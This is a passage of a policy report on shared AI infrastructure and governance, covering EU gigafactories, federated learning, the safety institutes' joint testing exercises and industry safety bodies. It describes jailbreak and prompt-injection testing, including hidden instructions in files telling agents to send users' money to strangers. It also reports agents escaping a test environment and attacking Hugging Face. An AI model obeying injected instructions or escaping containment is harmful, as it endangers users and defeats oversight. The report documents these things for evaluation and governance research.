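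Bidders have other doubts. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which relays another outlet's anonymous interviews, reports that few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. The tender reportedly calls for capacity to be split equally between training models and running them, while the industry sources put demand at about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. These sources may be bargaining for better terms, but their complaint about money is easy to check. The first phase adds up to €1 billion of EU money (4 × 100 million + 3 × 200 million), which matches the amount Fakti.bg reports is available. The second adds up to €4 billion and depends on an EU budget for 2028 to 2034 that governments haven't yet agreed, so a company that builds for that phase can't be sure of the funding.

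One bid would spread a gigafactory over several countries. The Finnish company Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia and three partners plan linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*. They call the project federated and argue that it would reduce reliance on any single site or supplier. The EU's rules allow this if the sites have very fast links between them and at least one is large enough to count as a gigafactory alone. The rules also require one consortium to operate all the sites as a single technical system, so authority over them would be mostly central.

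Joint ownership also can't give the members control over a layer they don't own. The Commission has signed letters of intent with the American companies AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm so that the winners can get hardware. This reduces the risk of a shortage but leaves the project dependent on foreign suppliers and, in practice, on American export policy. Garrido-Merchán's warning about pooling a single layer applies here, because Europeans could control the building, the computing hours and the access rules and still be unable to replace the chips.

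### A central laboratory instead

EuroHPC supplies supercomputers and lets users decide what to build with them. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed that governments also build AI systems together. Its proposed "CERN for AI" would cost €30 to 35 billion over three years, close to the €30 billion that the European Commission hopes to raise for gigafactories. But two-thirds of the gigafactory money would come from companies, which will want most of the computing time for their own purposes.

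A board of member states would govern the laboratory, with only partly weighted votes. Partial weighting may shift less power than it seems to. If the four institutes divided half of their votes equally and the other half by payment, A would have 35 votes instead of 45, and D would have 17.5 instead of 10. But at a threshold of 51, the same coalitions would win as before, so A would have just as much power.

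The blueprint has full and partial members, as well as two security levels. Keeping membership separate from security level would avoid the problems of a single ranking. The board could suspend or expel a member. Expulsion would end a country's access to the laboratory's computers and future research, but not to any model weights it had already copied.

A central laboratory would take more power from its members than EuroHPC does. A country that loses a vote in EuroHPC can still run what it likes in its own share of computing time. Members of a laboratory that trains one model must decide together what to train, how to test it and whether to release it, and those who lose the vote have no separate model. Having a single model leaves only one set of dangerous weights to guard, but governments should be more careful about the voting rule before they join, because a bad rule would harm them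 much more than a longer wait for computing time.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (November 2025) discusses joint development among countries more generally, including their shares of the world's compute. These shares indicate which coalitions are worth discussing, but adding them up overstates what governments could pool. Suppose three countries have 4, 3 and 3 percent of the world's compute, for a total of 10 percent. If private companies own most of the chips and the governments can commit only a fifth of the total, the project has 2 percent, spread over three countries with different electricity prices and export rules. A group that buys new chips for one site, as the laboratory would, avoids some of these difficulties but must first raise the money.

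### One model, separate data

Some institutions can't or won't pool their data, even if they would like a common model. The law may forbid a hospital to send out patient records, and a national library may not want to hand its archive to a foreign company. Project Tapestry is meant to let separate sites train one model while each keeps its own data. It comes from the AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and other organisations that IBM and Meta launched in 2023.

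Training of this kind, the federated learning that Garrido-Merchán distinguishes from federated governance, usually goes as follows:

1. A coordinator sends every site the same starting model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own data for a while.
3. The sites send back the changed weights, but not the data.
4. The coordinator combines them into one new model, often by averaging.
5. The coordinator sends out the new model and the sites repeat the process, perhaps hundreds of times.

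In the simplest version, the new value of each weight is

*w* = (*n*<sub>1</sub>*w*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub>*w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>k</sub>*w*<sub>k</sub>) / (*n*<sub>1</sub> + *n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *n*<sub>k</sub>)

where *n*<sub>i</sub> is the amount of data at site *i* and *w*<sub>i</sub> is the value that the site sends back. Suppose three sites have 600, 300 and 100 documents and return values of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8 for one weight. The average is 0.56. If each site counted equally, it would be 0.6. The averaging formula therefore works like weighted voting, with votes in proportion to data, although it looks like a technical detail. A site with a small language and a small archive would have good reason to object to it.

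The sites control their data throughout, but the weights they return can reveal something about it. Sites with very sensitive records therefore need further protection, such as adding random noise before they send the weights.

Keeping data local doesn't give the sites control over the finished model. Someone has to choose the starting model, set the averaging rule, and decide when training ends and who gets the weights. If the coordinator does all of this, the sites are only suppliers. A site can leave, but it can't easily remove what the model has already learned from its archive. Before the first round of training, the participants in Tapestry or any similar project should therefore have a written right to a copy of the finished model and a vote on its release. The right to a copy matters most, because each site could then adapt the model for its own users without asking the others. However,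 distributing copies would also make the release very hard to reverse and increase the number of places from which a dangerous model could leak.

### Gaia-X and the trouble with an unclear aim

Gaia-X is the usual cautionary example for European projects of this kind. The German and French governments presented it in 2020 as a way to reduce dependence on the American companies that dominate cloud computing, the renting of computers over the internet. European providers would keep their own machines and customers but follow common rules, so that customers could combine their services, move data between them and know whose laws applied. Eleven German and eleven French organisations founded an association in Brussels to write the rules.

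Companies from outside Europe could also join, and Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Huawei and Alibaba did. Only members headquartered in Europe could sit on the board, a form of layered membership that kept formal voting power with Europeans. But much of the association's work happened in the technical groups that drafted its standards, where a large company can send more people than a small one. Critics thought the project had let in the companies it was supposed to provide an alternative to.

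Scaleway, a French cloud provider and founding member, announced in November 2021 that it would not renew its membership, complaining that the project was now reinforcing the existing imbalance in the market. Scaleway still seems open to pooling, since TelecomTV lists it in AION, one of the consortia interested in a gigafactory.

Defenders of Gaia-X reply that it is a set of rules and labels for sharing data and was never meant to build a European rival to Amazon. They point to users such as Catena-X, a network for exchanging data in the car industry. They argue that the American companies had to be included because European manufacturers already kept their data on those companies' machines, and a standard that ignored them would have been of little use.

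The federation's defenders have a good case if the aim was to set common standards, but its critics do if the aim was to win back business for European providers. Politicians encouraged both hopes at the start. Every member kept control of its own services, so by that measure the federation worked. But the association couldn't make customers choose European providers, whatever voting rules its board used. EuroHPC has been slow and its AI factories have been poorly connected, but its members did agree on what to buy together and how to divide the computing time.

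## What has the network of government AI safety institutes achieved?

The ten members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science mostly share methods for testing AI models. Their main products so far are three joint testing exercises and a guide to good practice. Unlike EuroHPC, whose members own supercomputers together and have a regulation that sets who votes on what, the network has no shared machines or comparable regulation.

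### From Seoul to San Diego

The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate. The statement listed what cooperation "may include", such as coordinating research and developing tests together, but set no specific goals or mechanisms, as the Washington think tank CSIS observed in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024).

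The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was first called, dates its launch to a meeting in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The United States became chair. A fact sheet on the launch from NIST (2024), the American standards agency that houses the US institute, lists four priorities: safety research, best practices for testing, common approaches to matters such as interpreting test results, and inclusion and information sharing.

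The two leading members soon dropped "safety" from their names. The British institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later that year. According to the head of the South Korean institute, members also discussed renaming the Network when it met in Vancouver in July 2025, but some objected and the proposal failed (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*).

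The network took its present name at its next meeting, in San Diego in the first week of December 2025. The UK government announced the name on 9 December, along with the UK's new role as Network Coordinator, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, alongside a machine learning conference, and completed their first guide. Three institutes also published papers on questions left open in San Diego, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Singapore's institute covered how to test a whole AI system, not just the model inside it. Canada's argued for publishing as much as possible about an evaluation while withholding dangerous material, such as test questions on biological weapons. France's advised evaluators with little money to ask first which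 decision their results could change.

### What each member keeps

Each member has its own institute or office, budget and laws. Most of the figures below come from *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a 2024 survey by the Centre for Future Generations. The Australian and South Korean figures come from NIST's launch announcement. All these figures cover different periods and purposes, so they give only a rough idea of relative size.

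| Member | Body and main work | Announced funding |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute; tests models and contributes to guidance | A$2.2 million a year for research on AI-generated content |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute; research and testing | C$50 million over five years |
| European Union | AI Office; enforces the AI Act and tests models for systemic risk | €46.5 million to set up |
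| France | INESIA; develops and runs evaluations | Unclear in 2024 |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute; studies evaluation methods and possible standards | Unclear in 2024 |
| Kenya | No institute when it joined; wrote fraud tests for the third exercise | No figure at the launch |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre; testing, safer model design and tracing of AI-generated content | S$50 million to set up, in 2022 |
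| South Korea | Korean AI Safety Institute; testing, and research on AI-generated content | US$7.2 million over four years for that research |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute; tests frontier models before and after release | £100 million at the start |
| United States | CAISI; evaluates frontier models for the federal government | US$10 million for 2024/25 |

In 2024 the EU's AI Office was the only one of these bodies with regulatory powers. CFG thought this made it an awkward member, because an office that enforces the law may find it harder to win companies' trust. The British and American institutes relied instead on voluntary agreements with the companies.

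### The first exercise

In a trial in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They wanted to find out whether they would all get the same score. They knew the test was too easy to reveal anything new about the model.

Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the first scores for the same model differed, at 89.9 percent in Singapore, 94.8 percent in the UK and 96.4 percent in the US. The teams exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how long the model could write and how each program picked the final answer out of its text. A model can reason correctly and still lose the mark if the program cuts it off or misses its answer. After the corrections, Singapore's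 score was 96.2 percent.

The three teams caught this problem because they had set up their tests separately. If all three had run Singapore's original code, they would have agreed on a score that was about six points too low. This is a small example of why it is worth duplicating some work so that testers' mistakes are independent.

In a second test, on reading comprehension with some unanswerable questions, the three teams got different scores for the same model, and debugging could not remove the gap. The model scored 73.3 in the UK, 77.5 in Singapore and 82.7 in the US on a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. The US team had told the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions. The other two teams had used basic instructions, with four worked examples in Singapore and none in the UK. The scores therefore reflect how much help the model was given,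 and which one matters depends on what the tester wants to know.

The American institute also tested the model in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the team had supplied examples of step-by-step reasoning only in English, so the test may have widened the gap. This gave the Network a reason to bring in native speakers.

### The second exercise

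*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the next exercise, which Singapore led and the members presented in Paris in February 2025. Every member except the United States took part. They tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards).

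Singapore ran the tests in every language. A separate AI model judged the answers, and then people at the participating institutes judged them again. The human reviewers found one model's answers acceptable 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other's 73.7 percent. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaking. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. Surprisingly, both models did worse on privacy in English than in their best other language, by about 8 and 14 points.

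The AI judge disagreed with the human judges on 18.9 percent of the Japanese answers and 15 percent of the Telugu ones. They disagreed most often when the AI judge accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. For instance, when a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair, the model mentioned legal considerations but also explained what the sample would need. The AI judge passed this answer, but the human judge failed it.

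Local knowledge also exposed faults in the prompts. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, found that one of the copyright prompts concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem has been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so it would not be wrong for a model to help a Canadian copy it.

The results come from two models and mostly from single runs, with few people checking each language, so they are weak evidence about AI models in general. They are better evidence about AI judges, because the same fault appeared in several languages. In the next exercise, the members therefore used two AI judges, kept the judges' verdicts off the human reviewers' main worksheet so the verdicts would influence the reviewers less, and recorded invented facts and garbled language separately from unsafe behaviour.

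### The third exercise

By July 2025 the Network had moved on to agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. The same nine members took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two parts of this work, one led by Singapore and one by the UK.

Singapore's part tested two models on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were openly malicious, while others were harmless but contained a hidden trap, such as a file with an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not cause real damage. The two models passed an average of 46 percent and 23 percent of the tasks.

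Those figures reflect incompetence as well as danger. In English, agents failed about 30 percent of harmless tasks because they didn't know how to use a tool. Incompetence can also make a model look safe. For example, the smaller model scored 8 points higher on leaks in Farsi than in English. The Canadian reviewers found many more failed tool calls in Farsi and suspected that the model was simply worse at following the hidden instructions. They expect it to become less safe in Farsi as its Farsi improves.

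Judging agents was harder than judging conversations. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with people on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. They were usually too lenient.

The British part covered hacking. The UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models on 119 practice problems, and Kenya, Canada and South Korea helped to analyse the results. They varied one setting at a time to see which ones affected the score. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made little difference, and neither did doubling the amount of text a model could produce, although one model had hit that limit in about 81 percent of its failures on the harder problem set. More randomness in the output hurt one model and not the other. (The detailed analysis and the summary disagree about which.)

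Faulty test environments may have mattered more. A keyword search found signs of a technical fault, such as a missing file, in 13 percent of one model's failed attempts on the easier problem set and 40 percent of the other's. The instructions for one problem referred to "encrypt.py" as "encrypt.txt", and this mistake alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. The problems came from public test sets, so other testers may have attributed the same kind of failure to the model's limits.

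The United States did not take part in this exercise either, but the hacking tests used code that CAISI had written. By publishing software, a member can contribute to an exercise without joining it.

### What the 2026 guide recommends

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which carries the Network's initials, is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and let software do the marking. It takes them through the work in order:

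1. Decide why the test is necessary and define exactly what it should measure.
2. Choose a test that measures this, isn't too easy or too hard, and probably hasn't leaked into the model's training data.
3. Fix the marking rules, which should be the same for every model. The instructions given to each model may differ if the aim is to find the best it can do.
4. Adjust those instructions on one set of questions and take the final score from another.
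5. Start with small runs, keep complete records, and note the model version and every setting.
6. Read transcripts to look for cheating, faults and signs that the model knows it is being tested, and report how uncertain the results are.

Step 3 deals with the reading test from the first exercise. It would have required the three institutes to decide beforehand whether they wanted the model's score with basic instructions or its best score. The second exercise led to another recommendation, that evaluators should check an AI judge against human judgements on a sample of answers.

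For step 4, the guide suggests using two to five questions for trying things out, 70 to 80 percent of the rest for adjustments, and the remaining 20 to 30 percent for the final score. An evaluator who tunes and scores on the same questions will get an inflated result, because the instructions will be tailored to those questions. But splitting a small test leaves few questions for the final score. With 100 questions, about 22 might remain, and a model that got half of them right would have a margin of error of about 21 percentage points. The guide calls its percentages a rule of thumb and adds that the number of questions matters more.

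This advice is sensible and could help a new testing organisation avoid serious mistakes. But the guide leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, tests of how a model tends to behave, and studies of how much a model helps someone do harm. Those tests bear most directly on whether a frontier model is dangerous. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results, although common approaches to interpretation were among the Network's priorities in 2024, so two institutes could follow every step, get the same score and still disagree about whether the model is safe to release.

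### Who decides, who does the work and who pays

Adan and colleagues thought the Network was better described as a gathering of separate bodies than as a single body, because it began without formal procedures. In practice it seems to work by consensus. Some members blocked its new name in July 2025, and the Network adopted it in December once the members agreed.

The coordinator does much of what a secretariat would do. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (February 2026) commits the institute to turning the San Diego discussions into detailed guidance that year. It lists eight fairly general points of agreement, such as that evaluations need clear objectives and that reports should state their uncertainties. In the joint exercises, the lead institute does most of the organising. Singapore, for example, ran the main tests, wrote the instructions for human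 reviewers and combined everyone's results.

The network launched with separate pledges totaling "more than $11 million" for research on AI-generated content, and announced no common budget. The United States pledged $3.8 million, South Korea $1.8 million a year, and Australia about $1.4 million a year, while two foundations and a fund backed by AI companies pledged a combined $4.25 million. The American money was to come through USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration closed in 2025. Without a shared fund, the other members can continue if one loses its money, but a poorer member can take part only as far as its own budget or another member's support allows.

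### Why companies deal with one institute at a time

Nearly all the models in the joint exercises had published weights, so the institutes didn't need a company's permission to test them. They do need permission to test unreleased models. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to new models before and after release. The agreements were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

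The British institute had already tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. It shared the results with the American institute under a partnership between the two, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute*. Even these two institutes, the closest partners, ran "separate but complementary tests" when they tested an upgraded version that autumn, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

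The network has no legal identity, so it can't sign a contract or be held liable for a leak. Companies and governments also want to limit who sees sensitive results. Each agreement therefore covers one company and one institute, and the institute may share what it learns only as far as the agreement and its own government allow.

Events in 2026 showed that another member's government could interfere with such an agreement. The Trump administration told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities judged them secure, according to *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV Profit. Anthropic then stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, as LBC reported in *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

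The US government reversed the policy in October after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Narayan was confident that the institute could now test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome." The UK has the best-funded such institute and a close relationship with the US, so a smaller member would have had less to bargain with.

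For the four institutes and their cluster, this means that D may need permission from both the company and, in effect, the company's government to test an unreleased model. If that government is A's, A's staff may be unable to help even if they want to.

### New priorities, and China's absence

When the British institute changed its name, it dropped bias and free speech from its work to concentrate on the most serious risks, according to Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*. In the United States, the new emphasis was on innovation. The government renamed the US institute's consortium of more than 280 outside organisations in May 2026, again removing "safety". FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* treats this as part of a wider shift under President Trump.

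The testing has changed less than the names. CAISI is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), and one of the consortium's six working groups deals with chemical and biological security. The Network has also changed how it describes its work. In 2024 it described its purpose as safety, while in the 2026 guide it writes about measurement, trust and the adoption of AI. This probably helped keep the member governments together, because those that disagree about regulation can all support better measurement. But it also gives the Network less reason to ask what anyone should do about a bad result.

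China has never been a member of the Network, although its companies build some of the most capable models. Members can test those models after release, as the British and American institutes did with Kimi K3, but the Network gives them no route to earlier access and no regular contact with Chinese government testers. China's absence also affected the language tests. The Canadian reviewers judged the Cantonese answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, so a reviewer in Hong Kong might have judged them differently.

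Differences between governments' testing methods may become harder to reconcile if they wait. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) reports that China has ambitions to build alternative institutions for governing AI. If it builds them, two groups of governments could end up with different testing methods and little practice in comparing them.

### Does it meet Ostrom's principles?

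Elinor Ostrom's eight principles describe commons that lasted, so they offer a rough check on whether the Network has what it needs to last.

| Principle | In the Network |
|---|---|
| Boundaries | The same ten members since 2024, but no formal rule at the start for admitting others |
| Fit | Good in the exercises, where members supply the languages and skills they have |
| Collective choice | Members can block a decision; companies and the public have no vote |
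| Monitoring | Institutes check one another's results in the exercises, but the guide sets up no check on who follows it |
| Graduated sanctions | None announced |
| Conflict resolution | Technical staff compare code and records; ministers handle political disputes |
| Recognition | Governments created the institutes, and can redirect them or cut off their access |
| Nesting | Pairs of members work more closely inside the Network, and France has a seat alongside the EU |

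The Network does best at technical work. Its members monitored one another well in 2024, when three teams shared their code with each other and one corrected its score. Monitoring by users was the principle most closely linked to success in the studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed.

The lack of sanctions matters less than it would in a fishery, because nobody can use up a testing guide, and a country that reads one without contributing does no harm to the rest. Sanctions would become important if members shared secret test questions or early access to models, since a careless member could then hurt everyone. The Network has largely avoided this problem by sharing things that are safe to publish. Its weakness on the seventh principle is more serious, because the institutes depend on governments that can overrule them at any time.

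### Did informality help?

The Network moved quickly, with results from a joint test six months after the Seoul statement and three exercises completed by July 2025. The internet registries took much longer to review their own rules, although they had worked together for decades.

The Network has also lasted. Its ten members stayed through a change of government in Washington, the renaming of both leading institutes and two exercises without the Americans. The United States still takes part, at least formally: the 2026 guide builds on American draft guidance, and NIST published the points agreed in San Diego in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas*. The lack of a treaty may have helped the Network last, because the new administration might have withdrawn from one. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong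 to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, calls the Network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits.

But the Network asks little of its members, so they have few reasons to leave, and its survival is weak evidence of its strength. The guide came out a year after the third exercise and still deferred the subject of agents. The dispute over British access is better evidence, because a member's interests were at stake. One member's government had asked companies to shut out another member's institute, and ministers, not the Network, got the decision reversed. The members could agree to give a month's notice before making such a request, which would be a small commitment, but nobody in the Network could make the US government keep it.

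## Can competing AI companies run a common safety body?

Competing AI companies have run one common safety body since 2023, and three of them plan a stronger one. Such a body would have an advantage over the Network's government institutes, because its members own the unreleased models and could open them for testing. But the members compete for the same customers, and any of them could lose a lot of money if a test delayed a product.

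### The Forum and the Foundation

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The joint announcement, which Google published as *Frontier Model Forum*, limits membership to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to the models' safety, and are willing to contribute to joint work. Amazon and Meta joined in 2024.

The announcement defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced existing models. If this definition were taken literally, a model would stop qualifying as soon as it was released. Someone therefore has to judge which companies belong, and the founders were the first to do so.

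The Forum works much like FIRST. It collects good practice, supports research and helps companies warn one another about risks. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents, most of them running an unreleased OpenAI model, escaped from a test environment, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the details of such an incident are shared, other companies that run similar tests could use them to check their own environments. But the Forum's founding aims don't include testing members' models or punishing a member that ignores a warning.

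The Appia Foundation, established in 2026, has a narrower job. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, it will write open specifications that turn international standards into criteria that outside assessors can check. For example, a standard might require a developer to restrict access to its model weights, and a specification could list the records an assessor should inspect. Shared criteria would also let the maker of an application reuse evidence from the company that built the model, which should save work. Someone else still has to decide whether a developer must meet the standard.

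### From an essay to a Standards Authority

The plan for a stronger body began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called for a US-led standards body at the June 2026 G7 summit and set out the details in July. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he modeled the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. The federal government would oversee the AI body, and the industry would provide most of its funding. Its board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers.

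The process would go as follows:

1. The body chooses a set of benchmarks, and a model that scores above certain thresholds counts as a frontier model. Other models are exempt.
2. The developer voluntarily shares a frontier model up to 30 days before release.
3. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies help with tests that bear on national security.
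4. Once the tests prove reliable, passing them becomes a condition of release in the United States.

The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the companies and later develop its own private test sets. The timing in the second step is weak because "up to 30 days" before release sets a maximum but no minimum. A company could comply by handing over its model two days before release, which is far too late for serious testing.

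Hassabis wanted the body to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). His rivals Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called the idea thoughtful. Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had helped develop a similar plan for the White House.

The government's version then stalled. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find an industry consensus before the government got involved.

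OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* described a plan to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. No news report had confirmed a launch by early December 2026, so this report treats it as a plan.

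### What the Authority would do

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four proposed tasks. The Authority would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents, set qualifications for independent auditors, and define what the companies' existing voluntary promises require in practice. The last task may be the most useful at first, because a company can easily claim to have kept a vague promise.

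The working group hasn't agreed whether the Authority should also do its own testing. Some members think CAISI, the American government's testing centre, has too few resources to test models thoroughly. A second tester would help most if it wrote its own questions.

The group has considered well-known people from both American parties for the top jobs. For chief executive, it considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised the Trump administration, and Arati Prabhakar, who advised the Biden administration. For chair, it considered the former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice. The group had not approached everyone on its lists. Experts without a conflict of interest are hard to find. Of the possible scientific advisers, Beth Barnes runs METR, which might need the Authority's approval as an auditor, and Paul Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation.

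The Authority may come too late to influence the first round of auditors. On 29 September, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: technical safeguards, an internal team to check them, an external auditor, and an independent committee of the board. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month but set no date for the auditors to finish. So each company will probably pick an auditor before the Authority has decided what an auditor needs to know.

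California is addressing the same problem through public law. One recent act sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and another creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for their independence, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The Authority could adopt the state's standards if they turn out stricter than its own, or add its own to them if they turn out looser.

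### What FINRA has that the plan lacks

FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs or funds to set and enforce rules for its own members. It is a private non-profit that licenses brokers, watches the markets for manipulation and resolves disputes, as Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains. But its authority comes largely from the government. Federal law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, must approve most of its rules and hears appeals from firms it punishes.

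| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The Standards Authority plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must companies take part? | Yes, in most cases | Not at first, but passing the tests could later become a condition of release in the US | Membership rules undecided |
| Who pays? | Members, through fees | Mostly the industry | Not announced |
| Who sits on the board? | More public than industry governors | Independent experts and open-source representatives, in no fixed proportion | People under discussion for the top jobs, but no announced division of seats |
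| What can it do to a company that breaks the rules? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Keep its model out of the US market, once the tests are mandatory | Not set out |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The federal government | Nobody in government at the start |

Even with these powers, FINRA has critics who find it too lenient. Kahn cites Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement, who thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay FINRA's fines than to follow the rules. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", but it labeled none in the first year, although SLCG, a consultancy, found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it may have an interest in finding misconduct, but that alone would not easily explain the gap between 13 firms and none.

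The AI companies would therefore be copying a regulator that already struggles to be strict, and their safety body would lack the legal powers that make the regulator as strict as it is.

### Who would control it?

Companies that fund a body can influence it without voting. Suppose three companies each give the Authority 30 million dollars a year. Before writing up a bad test result, its staff would know that the company could threaten to leave over it, and that the Authority would then stand to lose access to that company's models and a third of its budget.

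Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, compare a safety body funded by AI companies to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They doubt that a public majority on the board would be enough, because public members can acquire conflicts of interest over time. They would instead split the work in three. Neutral sources, not AI companies, would fund the work of defining "safe" and "tested". The companies would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest institutions would carry out the evaluations.

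This is a better design than a single body, because a company that helped pay for the tools would have no influence over what counts as a pass. But neutral money is hard to find. Governments could supply it, but the American government has so far left the job to the industry, and a foundation that holds shares in an AI company wouldn't be neutral. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend agreements that commit a company to provide both money and model access for several years, including access to models it uses only internally. In the example, a company with three years left on its agreement couldn't punish the Authority for one bad result.

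Competitors also shouldn't see one another's test results before release. Musk has suggested that AI companies test one another's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). They have the skills, and a rival has good reason to look hard for faults. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and it could learn what its competitor was about to sell. It would be safer to let companies suggest tests and have the Authority's own staff run them in private.

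Some findings would need even more protection. Nguyen and colleagues note that FINRA examinations have never produced national security secrets, whereas a body with early access to every leading model would quickly become a prime target for spies. They want disclosures divided from the first day into public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details of dangerous abilities. These classes would work much like Thurnherr's, but the stakes would be higher because one break-in could expose the weaknesses of every member's models.

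### A cartel of large companies?

Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American companies in September of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needs rules, but said in a blog post quoted by The Straits Times that the disagreement was about who would write them, who could take part and whose interests they would serve. Consistent with that position, Cohere signed the Paris call for AI safety and security in November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, and so agreed to some independent testing, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports.

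Gomez has a commercial interest in weakening his rivals' plan, but his concern is reasonable. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated approval process, which start-ups and open-source developers would find much harder. If a full review cost $2 million, that would be 0.02 percent of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 10 percent for one that earns $20 million.

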